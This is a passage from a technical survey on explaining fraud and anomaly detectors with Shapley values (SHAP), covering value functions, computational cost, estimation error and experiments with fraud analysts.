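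In each tree, h is the depth of the leaf that the case reaches, with a correction if several training cases share that leaf. An isolation forest is therefore an average of ordinary decision trees whose leaves store path lengths, so TreeSHAP can divide E[h], the average of h over the trees, exactly among the features. A negative attribution means that the feature shortened the path and made the case look more anomalous.

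Those attributions do not carry over to s, because the exponential is not linear. Even the ranking of the features can change. Suppose c is 10, the background has two payments, and the forest takes the following average numbers of splits.

| Features kept | Splits, first background payment | Splits, second | Average splits | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0.467 |
| amount | 2 | 12 | 7 | 0.653 |
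| device | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.637 |
| both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.758 |

The device contributes more than the amount to the path length (−3.75 against −3.25), but the amount contributes more to the score (0.153 against 0.138). The order changes because the exponential in the score gives extra weight to the very short path of two splits.

A team that uses the forest only to rank payments can safely explain the average path length instead of the score, because the score always falls as the path length rises, so both produce the same list of alerts. The analyst has to use a sampling estimator to explain the published score itself, or to explain variants of the forest whose splits combine several features.

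Exact attributions can still point to the wrong features. Frye and colleagues tested isolation forests on 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In a normal case, all 20 features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the 1 percent that were outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the other 15. The forests detected every outlier, so a good explanation should have given those five features the largest attributions.

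Interventional explanations failed to do this for about a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often. Interventional explanations fail here because filling in the missing features can create a new outlier. This happens when the analyst keeps some of the 15 normal features, all close to 1, and fills the rest from a case where every feature is close to 0. The forest gives the new outlier a high score, so normal features get credit for anomalies that the calculation created.

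This is the best evidence for conditional values in anomaly detection, but the setting was unusually favorable. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they could sample from the true conditional distributions, which a bank would have to estimate.

### Autoencoders: the total error or one feature's error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a case into a few numbers and then reconstructs the case from them. After training on normal cases, it tends to reconstruct unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. This error is usually a sum over features, but the features with the largest errors may not be the ones that made the case unusual.

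An autoencoder's reconstruction error for each column can be misleading about which column is unusual. Suppose two columns always agree in normal data, and the autoencoder compresses them into their average and rebuilds both from it. It rebuilds a payment with values of 4 and 0 as 2 and 2, so each column has a squared error of 4, for a total of 8. If normal payments of this kind have 0 in both columns, only the first column is unusual, yet the errors are equal.

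Shapley values with (0, 0) as the baseline divide the error correctly. The analyst can explain either of two outputs:

- **The total error.** The first column gets all 8 and the second gets 0.
- **The second column's error.** The first column gets all 4, which shows that the second looks wrong only because the first changed.

Explaining the autoencoder's total reconstruction error suits a team that wants one list of reasons for an alert. If an investigator already sees that a field looks wrong, explaining the error for that field alone can show which inputs led the autoencoder to reconstruct a different value.

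*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) applied KernelSHAP to this problem. Takeishi and Kawahara, who later proposed a different method, describe the 2019 method as explaining the reconstruction, not the total error. A Shapley value divides a single number, and a reconstruction has one number per feature, so the method explains each reconstructed feature separately. Antwarg and colleagues report that their explanations were more robust than LIME's, and that the features they identified reduced the anomaly score more effectively than those from other methods.

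### Why outliers are hard to fill in

In the two-column example, a payment with 4 in both columns is also normal. If that payment is the baseline, the second column gets the full attribution of 8 and the first gets 0. The payment being explained is unusual because its columns disagree, and nothing in it shows which column is wrong, so the choice of baseline determines which one gets the attribution.

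In *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) argue that no fixed set of replacement values can work well for anomaly detection, because the right replacement depends on both the case and the features kept. They also doubt that conditional values are realistic, because a model of the conditional distribution learns from ordinary cases, and an anomaly by definition lies where there are few or none. Some simple detectors are exceptions. In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, Takeishi (2019) computed the conditional averages exactly for a probabilistic version of principal component analysis, a linear compression method.

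For other detectors, Takeishi and Kawahara propose a value function designed for anomaly scores:

v(S) = the lowest anomaly score of any case near x that has the same values as x for the features in S

In effect, the missing features take whatever nearby values make the case look most normal. If the score stays high, the kept features must be anomalous by themselves or in combination. In the two-column example, a payment with 4 in the first column could be normal, and so could one with 0 in the second. Each column alone therefore has a value of 0, and both together have a value of 8. Each column gets an attribution of 4, which is a fair way to describe a disagreement between the two.

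Finding the lowest score separately for every coalition would take far too long, so the method uses two shortcuts. It searches for a nearby low point by penalizing distance from the original case, instead of searching a fixed neighborhood. It also runs this search only for the empty coalition and for each feature alone, which takes d + 1 searches for d features, and averages the results to get replacement values for larger coalitions. The paper describes this as practical for 100 to 500 features, a range that includes IEEE-CIS. But the search follows the slope of the anomaly score, and an isolation forest's score changes in steps, so the method does not suit isolation forests without modification.

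To test it, they changed one randomly chosen feature of a normal case by one to two standard deviations (or flipped it, in yes-or-no data) and checked how highly each method ranked that feature. They did this for all 24 combinations of six datasets and four anomaly scores. The measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the changed feature always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. These are the results for one of the four scores, which comes from a Gaussian mixture model and measures how improbable a case is.

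| Dataset | KernelSHAP, fixed references | KernelSHAP, nearest neighbors | Lowest nearby score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Breast cancer | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Network intrusion | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Lymph | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Musk | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

In the 24 combinations, the new value function beat KernelSHAP with fixed references 22 times. It beat KernelSHAP with the case's nearest neighbors as references 15 times, tied twice and lost seven times. Using nearest neighbors as references therefore brings much of the benefit without a new value function, though this approach failed badly on the lymph data.

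The test also favors the method somewhat, because each artificial anomaly was a normal case with one feature changed, and the method looks for a normal case nearby. The results for real anomalies were less consistent. Nobody knew which features were responsible for those, so Takeishi and Kawahara instead used the features that differed most between normal and anomalous cases. Of the six datasets, the network-intrusion data is the closest to fraud. There, the simplest approach, scoring each feature separately, did best for the Gaussian mixture model in the artificial test, with 0.87.

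### Choosing a question and a test

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from tests that assume one side's definition. A better procedure is to write down the question first, then pick a test that could show that the chosen values are wrong.

| Question | What replaces missing features | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs drive this detector's score? | Values from all payments, interventional | Replace the top-ranked inputs and run the detector again |
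| Why does this alert not look genuine to the detector? | Values from legitimate payments, interventional | Replace the top-ranked inputs with legitimate values and measure how far the score falls |
| Which features carry information about fraud? | Values from similar payments, conditional | Retrain without the top-ranked features and measure the loss of accuracy |
| Which fields make this payment an outlier? | Nearby values that look normal | Alter known fields in normal payments and check whether they rank first |

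Test anomalies created by altering fields should match the ways real payments go wrong. Some should involve changes to several related fields at once, because the methods differ most when features are correlated.

A team can also check how much the choice matters by explaining a few hundred past alerts with each candidate and counting how often the main reason changes. If it rarely changes, the fastest method is good enough. If it often changes, the test should use the alerts on which the candidates disagree.

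## What an explanation costs at scale, and how much error is acceptable

A bank that runs a stack, or buys its score from a vendor, cannot use the exact tree algorithms and has to pay for explanations in model runs. The time they take is close to a simple product:

time = cases × coalitions per case × background cases × time per prediction

According to the SHAP Python package's documentation, KernelSHAP uses 2d + 2,048 coalitions by default for d features, or 2,108 for 30 features. With 100 background cases, each explanation takes 210,800 predictions. The table applies this count to the labeled IEEE-CIS data, first at the speed of Wu's detector and then for a hypothetical stack that takes a millisecond per prediction.

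| What the bank explains | Cases | Predictions | At 4.5 microseconds | At 1 millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One payment | 1 | 210,800 | 0.9 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| The top 1 percent | 5,905 | 1.2 billion | 1.6 hours | 14 days |
| Every payment | 590,540 | 124 billion | 6.5 days | 3.9 years |

Explaining only the alerts cuts the time a hundredfold and adds no error, so it should come before any other way of saving time. It doesn't work for a detector that uses SHAP values to compute its scores. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, for example, Uddin and Aziz weight two models on each transaction by how closely their SHAP values agree.

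A team that only wants to know which features matter most overall can explain a sample of cases. In *φ-Table* (2025), rankings from 50 to 300 explained cases were close to a ranking from up to 600. But 300 random IEEE-CIS payments would include only about ten frauds, so a team interested in fraud should draw its sample from the alerts.

KernelSHAP's default coalition budget hardly grows with the number of features. It covers every coalition for up to 11 features. With 30 features, it allows 70 coalitions per feature, but with all 432 IEEE-CIS columns, it allows fewer than seven. Keeping 70 per feature for those columns would take about 30,000 coalitions, ten times the default.

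Another default setting can distort the result directly. Since version 0.47.0, the package's KernelSHAP has selected only ten features per explanation unless the analyst changes the setting. With 30 features, the other 20 get zero, even if the model uses them. The attributions must still add up to the full difference in output, so the ten selected features also get any credit the other 20 should have had.

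### Eight fraud models in 2021

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021), Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues published one of the few sets of run times for explaining fraud models. They trained eight kinds of model on IEEE-CIS, using 24 columns that had at least some description. The boosted model, random forest and isolation forest had 100 trees each, and the boosted trees were up to 12 levels deep. They then explained a single fraudulent transaction with LIME, and with SHAP using three sizes of background sample. The table gives the times in seconds.

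| Model | SHAP, 600 background cases | 1,000 | 4,000 | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 4.3 | 7.0 | 30.6 | 4.4 |
| Logistic regression | 3.8 | 6.4 | 26.4 | 4.4 |
| Decision tree | 3.9 | 6.2 | 27.6 | 4.4 |
| Random forest | 22.7 | 35.7 | 221.7 | 4.6 |
| Gradient boosting | 120.0 | 193.3 | 241.8 | 5.2 |
| Neural network | 6.3 | 11.1 | 33.8 | 4.4 |
| Autoencoder | 9.3 | 14.7 | 73.9 | – |
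| Isolation forest | 39.1 | 72.0 | 318.6 | – |

The product formula accounts for most of this. If Psychoula and colleagues used KernelSHAP's default budget, 600 background cases required about 1.26 million predictions, so the boosted model took about 95 microseconds per prediction and the logistic regression about 3. For most of the models, increasing the background cases from 1,000 to 4,000 multiplied the time by three to five. The boosted model's time rose by only a quarter, although the formula predicts that it would quadruple to about 770 seconds. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, and that entry is best ignored.

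They recommend 600 background cases, partly because SHAP then took about as long as LIME. That was true for the simple models, but SHAP took 23 times as long as LIME for the boosted model. Their other reason was that the average output for this sample came closest to the model's overall average. A larger random sample should usually come closer still, so this was probably chance.

A further experiment used one background of only normal transactions and another of only fraudulent ones. The top features stayed fairly consistent for naive Bayes, logistic regression and the decision tree, but changed more for the random forest, the boosted model and the neural network. The autoencoder was fairly robust. The isolation forest kept mostly the same top features in a different order. These results come from one transaction. The changes are not errors, because SHAP explains the prediction relative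 to a different baseline in each case.

The long times for tree models are now mainly of historical interest. Psychoula and colleagues deliberately chose explanation methods that treat every model as a black box, so they did not take advantage of the tree structure of four of their eight models. The WOODELF-HD algorithm of Wettenstein and colleagues took less than a millisecond per IEEE-CIS transaction for a boosted model with the same number of trees and depth limit, using a far larger background.

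That average comes from explaining a large batch. But the algorithm's tables depend only on the trees and the background data, so a bank could in principle build them once per model and use them to explain each new alert. For 100 trees six levels deep, the tables would hold at most about 2.5 million numbers. At 12 levels they could reach 20 billion, so a bank with trees that deep would do better to explain its alerts in batches.

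### SHAP and LIME on a laptop in 2026

de Lima and Pisani (2026), in *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques*, report much shorter times. They tested five kinds of classifier on three card-fraud datasets, with 19 of the IEEE-CIS columns, and ran everything on a laptop. SHAP took between 0.01 and 1.72 seconds. LIME took between 0.02 and 0.41 seconds, after a one-time set-up of two to four seconds. The slowest SHAP result was for a random forest on IEEE-CIS, the kind of model that had taken Psychoula and colleagues at least 23 seconds.

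Two defaults in the SHAP package probably explain much of the gap. De Lima and Pisani supplied their whole training set as the background, but the package reduces a large background to 100 cases. They also used the package's general interface, which chooses an algorithm to suit the model, so their times may come from different algorithms for different classifiers and are not a measurement of KernelSHAP.

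De Lima and Pisani conclude that SHAP gave better explanations than LIME but usually took longer. Their evidence that the explanations were better is weak. They counted how many of the ten features with the largest weights in a logistic regression appeared in each explanation's top ten. On IEEE-CIS, SHAP matched 39 to 66 percent of them and LIME 40 to 59 percent. That dataset has 19 features, so ten picked at random would match 53 percent on average. On the dataset with 12 features, random picks would match 83 percent on average, and both methods scored between 81 and 87 percent. Only the dataset with 30 features gave results clearly above chance.

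Psychoula and colleagues used the same standard. For their supervised models, SHAP matched eight features and LIME matched seven, compared with about four expected by chance. SHAP matched only four each for the autoencoder and the isolation forest. Even a perfect explanation could score badly on this test, because a forest can rely on different features from a logistic regression.

### How many background cases

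An interventional attribution is an average over background cases. If attributions computed against single background cases have a standard deviation of s, the average over m randomly drawn cases has a standard error of s/√m.

In the three-feature example, the amount's attribution was 0.29 against every legitimate payment and 0 against every fraudulent one. If 3.5 percent of the background cases are fraudulent, the standard deviation of the attribution across them, s, is 0.053. The standard error is then 0.017 with 10 background cases and 0.005 with 100. In real data, s would usually be larger because legitimate payments differ from one another.

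Sampling more coalitions does not reduce the error from the background sample. The attributions still add up correctly, because their total is the difference between the model's output and its average output over that same sample. A bank normally reuses one background sample for every explanation, which shifts many attributions in the same direction, so averaging over 1,000 alerts removes most of the noise from sampling coalitions but not the background error.

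*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that SHAP values and feature rankings became more stable as the background grew. It recommends using the largest background that is practical, and doing a pilot run with about 100 cases to find that size. The evidence comes from one dataset and one deep-learning model.

*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) proposes choosing the background sample by kernel thinning, which looks for a small set of cases whose distribution stays close to that of the full data. In its tests, explanations based on thinned samples were more accurate and varied less than those based on random samples of the same size. A team that wants to compare against particular payments has to select those payments before thinning.

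For a large background, the SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference value or summarizing the data by k-means, which groups similar cases and replaces each group with its center. Both save time, but a center is an average and may not match any possible payment. Tree scores also change in steps, so the score of an average payment can be far from the group's average score.

A bank that estimates attributions by permutation sampling can reduce the error by drawing a new background case for each feature order instead of running every order against the same 100 cases. In the three-feature example, running 100 orders against 100 background cases gives the amount's attribution a standard error of about 0.02. Running 10,000 orders with one random background case each takes about as many model runs and gives a standard error of 0.002. The first design is less accurate because it uses only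 100 orders, and the choice of orders is the main source of error.

### Grouping features

Treating several columns as one feature lets KernelSHAP sample more coalitions per feature. If a bank sorts the 432 IEEE-CIS columns into 30 groups, KernelSHAP's default setting samples 70 coalitions per group, up from fewer than seven per column.

When the bank groups features, it loses the division of credit within each group, and the totals can also change. Suppose an analyst groups the amount and the new device in the three-feature detector. Only four coalitions remain, and the group gets 0.53 and the foreign card 0.07. When each feature is computed separately, the amount and the device add up to 0.54 and the card gets 0.06. The card gets more with grouping because the surplus that requires all three features is split two ways instead of three.

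The SHAP package can also cluster correlated columns and still give each column its own attribution. The results are Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value that counts only the orders in which members of a group arrive together. In the example, four of the six orders qualify, and the amount gets 0.285, the device 0.245 and the card 0.07. These are correct Owen values, but they are not estimates of the ordinary Shapley values. An analyst who switches on clustering to save time should label the results as Owen values.

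### Surrogate trees and learned explainers

Wettenstein and colleagues note that people also use tree ensembles as stand-ins for more complex models and pipelines. A bank could train a boosted model to predict its stack's scores, then use TreeSHAP to explain the boosted model instead of the stack. By linearity, the error in each attribution is the Shapley value of the difference between the two models. If their scores differ by at most δ on every payment the calculation uses, each attribution is off by at most 2δ, so a score gap of up to 0.02 allows an error of up to 0.04.

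The bound applies to the inputs the calculation uses, most of which combine feature values from the explained payment and a background case. A surrogate that matches the stack closely on real payments may match it badly on these mixtures, so the bank should train and test the surrogate on both.

Estimators such as RegressionMSR, which fit a separate surrogate for each payment, also correct the surrogate's errors. Thies and colleagues tested such corrections on 32 tabular datasets. The corrections reliably improved the attributions of single features, but for joint effects they could add more noise than they removed. The researchers therefore recommend them mainly when there are fewer than 30 features.

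A learned explainer replaces most of the sampling with a prediction. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to output all of a case's attributions in one step. Its training minimizes KernelSHAP's weighted regression error across many cases, so nobody has to compute finished explanations for the network to copy. Stochastic amortization, which Covert and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the network on quick, noisy estimates. If each estimate equals the true attribution φ plus random noise ε that averages zero, the expected squared error of a prediction g is

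(g − φ)² + Var(ε)

The noise adds a constant, so the best prediction is still φ.

If a bank makes such estimates for 50,000 payments, each with a twentieth of the normal number of model runs, it uses as many runs as 2,500 full explanations would. That is fewer than half the runs needed to explain the 5,905 alerts in the first table. A learned explainer could therefore save time even for a bank that explains only its alerts, provided that the bank does not retrain the detector often, because after retraining the explainer still describes the old model.

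The drawback is that extra computing when explaining a payment does not improve the network's answer. The network's error is also likely to be largest for payments unlike those it was trained on, and new kinds of fraud produce such payments. A bank that uses such a network should check its explanations by running a sampling estimator on a random sample of alerts and on all the most unusual ones.

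### Which errors matter

How much error is acceptable depends on what people do with the attributions. A monthly chart of average attributions can be accurate even if each attribution has a lot of random error, because those errors largely cancel across thousands of payments. An investigator who reads three reasons for one alert needs those three to be right. An auditor who reopens the alert a year later also needs to get the same three.

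Mohammadi and colleagues measured the error in individual explanations of text classifiers with 5,000 word features, using 30 background texts and a budget of 1,000 samples. Their own method can exploit the structure of these classifiers, which gave them nearly exact values for comparison. For each text, they divided the largest error in any attribution by the text's largest attribution. The table gives medians over 20 texts. SamplingSHAP is an estimator in the SHAP package that samples feature orders.

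| Texts | KernelSHAP error | KernelSHAP time | SamplingSHAP error | SamplingSHAP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 26% | 9.1 s | 54% | 0.9 s |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 12% | 19.7 s | 38% | 1.6 s |
| Text-message spam | 43% | 3.2 s | 85% | 0.4 s |
| Emotions | 10% | 10.8 s | 16% | 1.0 s |

An error of 43 percent can make a word that contributes nothing appear to have almost half the weight of the most important one. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that neither estimator resolves the attributions at this budget. Their own method had negligible errors and took under 0.7 seconds, although it ran on a GPU and the two estimators did not.

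KernelSHAP appears more accurate here, but it ran for about ten times as long as SamplingSHAP. If SamplingSHAP's error is inversely proportional to the square root of its running time, running it for as long as KernelSHAP would cut its error to about a third, which is below KernelSHAP's on all four collections.

These percentages don't transfer directly to fraud models. The budget was one coalition for every five features, much less than KernelSHAP's default allows even for 432 columns. But only words that occur in the text or the background can affect the result, so fewer than 5,000 features mattered. If the researchers left the ten-feature default on, that would also explain part of KernelSHAP's error.

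Stability is different from accuracy, and published stability figures can be easy to misread. Uddin and Aziz ranked features by their SHAP values in 30 random subsamples of 200 IEEE-CIS transactions, then computed Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | SHAP method | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | TreeSHAP | 0.99 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | made for neural networks | 0.50 |
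| Transformer | made for neural networks | 0.51 |
| Graph neural network | KernelSHAP | 1.00 |

Uddin and Aziz treat values of W above 0.7 as stable enough for regulatory documentation. But their test compares rankings for different groups of transactions, not repeated explanations of the same transaction. W may therefore be low only because the model relies on different features for different transactions. Single explanations can also contain large errors even when W is high, because averaging over 200 transactions shrinks independent noise by a factor of 14. The graph network's perfect score applies to 64 numbers that the network computes internally from the transactions, and an investigator could not interpret those numbers.

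A stable ranking may not be very informative either. When Uddin and Aziz kept only the five top-ranked features, XGBoost's AUC was 0.50, meaning it scored a random fraud above a random legitimate payment half the time, which is no better than guessing.

The relevant test for an investigator is whether explaining the same alert twice gives the same main reason. In the three-feature example, an estimate from 100 random orders wrongly ranks the device above the amount about one time in six, so two independent runs would disagree about the main reason 27 percent of the time. Reducing the ranking error to less than one time in 100 would take about 560 orders. Following each order with its reverse removes the error in this example, because every such pair ranks the amount first.

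Fixing the random seed produces the same attributions on every run without making them more accurate. This is useful for an audit trail, but a team that fixes the seed before testing its estimator's stability will see no variation between runs, however few samples it uses.

### Choosing a budget

A bank can settle most of these questions with a few hundred past alerts.

1. Look for an exact method first. If the score is a sum of trees, use one and check that the attributions add up. On forests 100 levels deep, Mohammadi and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's totals were off by about a billion because of rounding errors, so this check is worthwhile for very deep trees.
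2. Time the model on a large batch of payments, and use the product formula to find how many coalitions and background cases the bank can afford per alert.
3. Compute reference explanations for about 200 past alerts, with at least 20 times that budget and a much larger background. Include alerts from different products and different kinds of fraud.
4. Explain the same alerts several times at the affordable budget. First change only the sampled coalitions, then only the background sample, and count how often the top three reasons differ from the reference. Spend more on whichever change does more damage.
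5. Choose the smallest budget that meets a target set in advance, such as the right main reason for 95 percent of alerts. With 200 alerts, the measured percentage has a margin of about three points either way.
6. Repeat the test whenever the bank retrains the detector.

The budget can vary by alert. *permshap*, a function for the statistics language R, computes exact values for up to eight features. For more features, it keeps sampling until the estimates are precise enough and reports standard errors. According to ModelOriented's documentation, the permutation method in the Python package does neither, so a Python user has to repeat the explanation with different seeds to get an error estimate. Either way, sampling can stop early for an alert with one dominant reason, which leaves more computing time for alerts whose top reasons are close.

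None of these studies measures how often a fraud stack's top reasons change between runs at a default budget, or compares estimates for such a stack with exact values. Grouping 432 columns into 15 would make the comparison with exact values practical, because each alert would then have 32,768 coalitions. With 100 background cases, evaluating them would take about 15 seconds at the speed of Wu's detector, or just under an hour for a stack that needs a millisecond per prediction. Learned explainers need to be tested on data in which the fraud changes over time, since their errors should grow as new payments become less like the ones they trained on.

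## Whether explanations help the people who investigate alerts

A bank can use SHAP values to help an investigator decide an alert, to help an engineer debug the detector, or to justify a decision to a customer or supervisor. The first use succeeds if the investigator makes better decisions, or equally good ones faster, the second if the engineer finds faults, and the third if the customer or supervisor gets an accurate account of what the bank did. Nearly all the experiments concern the investigator, and so far they have found little or no benefit.

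### Why a false alarm looks like fraud

*Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* tests four classifiers on a public set of 284,807 card payments, of which 492 are fraudulent. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that no more than 1 percent of legitimate payments in the validation data raised an alert. On new data, the classifiers caught about 79 to 83 percent of the fraud, but four in five alerts were false even for the most precise classifier.

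On average, the top three features accounted for about 54 percent of an alert's total absolute attribution for real fraud and 55 percent for false alarms, so an investigator cannot tell the two apart by how concentrated the attribution is. This measure ignores which features are in the top three, and two alerts with the same percentage could have none of them in common.

A more basic reason to expect the resemblance is that SHAP divides the score among the features, and a false alarm has a high score too. Suppose the three-feature detector scores two large payments, each made from a new device with a foreign card. One is from a thief and the other is from a customer on holiday with a new phone. Both payments get the same score and the same attributions because nothing in the calculation distinguishes them.

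Alerts with different attributions can also be equally likely to be fraud. Suppose a detector's score is exactly the probability of fraud given all the features it uses. Then among payments with the same score, the share of fraud equals that score whatever their attributions, so an investigator who knows the score learns nothing more about the probability of fraud from the attributions.

Explanations can therefore help in two ways. They may reveal that the detector is wrong, for example when a score depends heavily on the foreign card and the investigator knows that the gang behind last year's foreign-card fraud is in prison. They may also suggest where to look for evidence that was not in the detector's data, as when a large attribution to the device gives the investigator a reason to ask the customer about a new phone. Only experiments with people can show how often either happens.

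### Students deciding simplified alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, ran two experiments with 159 participants, mostly students. Neither experiment used fraud data. In the first, 102 undergraduates judged whether a random forest had correctly predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw ten positive predictions, each with the model's confidence score and five features, and then the same ten with SHAP values added.

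The students' accuracy was 59 percent without SHAP and 61 percent with it. A separate test showed that any true difference was probably smaller than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence than just failing to find a difference. In another round, the students reported nearly the same mental effort with and without SHAP. However, the design may have hidden some benefit because students committed to an answer before they saw the explanation.

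The second experiment avoided this by showing each participant a case only once. In it, 57 people judged predictions about whether pupils would pass mathematics, using 13 features. Again there was no significant difference in accuracy or effort, but the accuracy estimate was so imprecise that SHAP could have done anything from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

SHAP did change how people reasoned. For one pupil, only two of the 20 participants who saw no explanation mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw that this feature had a large SHAP value. Explanations can draw attention to a feature without improving decisions.

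### Three fraud analysts and two experimental designs

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on real fraud reviews. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer that were hard for the retailer's random forest to classify. They first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree models. It listed six features, with those that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green.

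Half the payments in this experiment were fraudulent, far more than analysts normally see. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the work with the same analysts and retailer but made several changes:

- They kept the actual fraud rate of 15 percent among payments sent for review.
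- Analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague as well as approve or decline it. The researchers counted an escalated payment as correctly decided but added ten minutes to its review time.
- They used 500 payments for each condition, up from 200 or 300.
- They added two placebos. One "explanation" listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.
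- They measured the money lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

The loss measure counts a missed fraud as three times the payment's value and a wrongly blocked payment as 0.8 times its value. These weights include estimated future costs, such as attracting more fraud or losing a customer.

| Information shown | 2021 accuracy | 2021 time | 2022 accuracy | 2022 loss | 2022 time |
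|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

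In the 2021 study, accuracy fell by 11 points when analysts saw the score. SHAP seemed to recover most of that drop, but the recovery was not statistically significant. In the 2022 study, the score raised accuracy, and no explanation made a significant difference to accuracy or to the money lost. Explanations that showed random features did about as well as SHAP, and reviews took 16 seconds longer with SHAP than with the score alone.

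The fraud rate explains much of the difference in accuracy between the studies. In 2021, analysts who saw only the data caught 36 percent of the fraud and wrongly declined 16 percent of legitimate payments. At a fraud rate of 15 percent, the same rates would give 77 percent accuracy, almost exactly the 2022 figure. The same adjustment gives 72 percent with the score and 79 percent with SHAP, so the fraud rate does not explain why the score hurt accuracy in one study and helped in the other. With only three analysts, differences in experience or task order could be responsible.

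Accuracy is a poor measure of performance at this fraud rate. Approving every payment would be right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if all payments were the same size, approving them all would lose about 13 percent of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

The times also need careful interpretation, because they include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment. Analysts escalated 5.9 percent of payments with data alone, 2.2 percent with the score and 3.2 percent with SHAP. The penalty therefore accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved and six of the 16 seconds that SHAP added. The order of the explanations may also have affected the results. Analysts saw SHAP first and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations.

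The 2022 study was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on fraud detection. Each condition had about 75 frauds, enough to reliably detect only changes of about 20 percentage points or more in the share caught. The analysts caught 49 percent with the score alone and 38 percent with SHAP, a gap that chance could explain. The study is good evidence that SHAP did not help these analysts much, but it does not rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

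The analysts liked the explanations more than these results justify. They said they were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone, 27 percent with SHAP and 36 percent with LIME, which had the highest losses. In interviews, they asked for more context, such as how the listed features related to their team's past decisions and how accurate earlier explanations had been.

### Eight versions of SHAP in 2026

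Disappointing results with one version of SHAP might come from its value function. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this with 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from a private card-fraud dataset and four public datasets on health, credit and income. A learned explainer produced the attributions for each of eight value functions, and participants saw the four largest attributions as a bar chart with short written reasons. Some reviews showed no explanation.

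The table gives odds ratios. An accuracy ratio of 1.19, for example, means the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times as high as with no explanation. Clarity is relative to the average of participants' ratings of the explanations.

| What replaces a missing feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
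| A random value from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Background cases (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Background values, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Cases similar on the kept features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Small changes that would alter the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

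None of the accuracy ratios differed significantly from 1, but the choice of value function affected people's confidence and how clear they found the explanations. Conditional values raised confidence the most, with no sign of better decisions. People found explanations clearest when each missing feature was drawn separately from the background data.

These estimates are also too imprecise to rule out useful effects. For conditional values, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 75 percent of the time without an explanation, that interval would correspond to 67 to 81 percent accuracy with one.

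Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias but does not prove it. A direct test would check whether explanations make people more likely to accept the model's wrong predictions.

Automated tests of explanations could not replace asking people. Explanations that replaced missing features with zero did best on a common test, which removes the top-ranked features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, but participants found them the most confusing. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

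### Turning attributions into a narrative

Investigators may have trouble with the format of SHAP charts rather than the information in them. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A LightGBM model scores accounts on 280 features, TreeSHAP divides each score among the features, and a language model turns the ten largest attributions into a narrative for the analyst. Analysts reported that these narratives took less mental effort than the raw SHAP charts.

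When a bank replaced its rule-based system with a new detector and narrative explanations, the proportion of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61 to 89 percent, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Because the detector and the explanations changed together, these figures do not show what the narratives contributed. A fluent narrative can also make a weak reason sound convincing. A fair test would have analysts investigate the same alerts with the narrative, with a chart and with neither.

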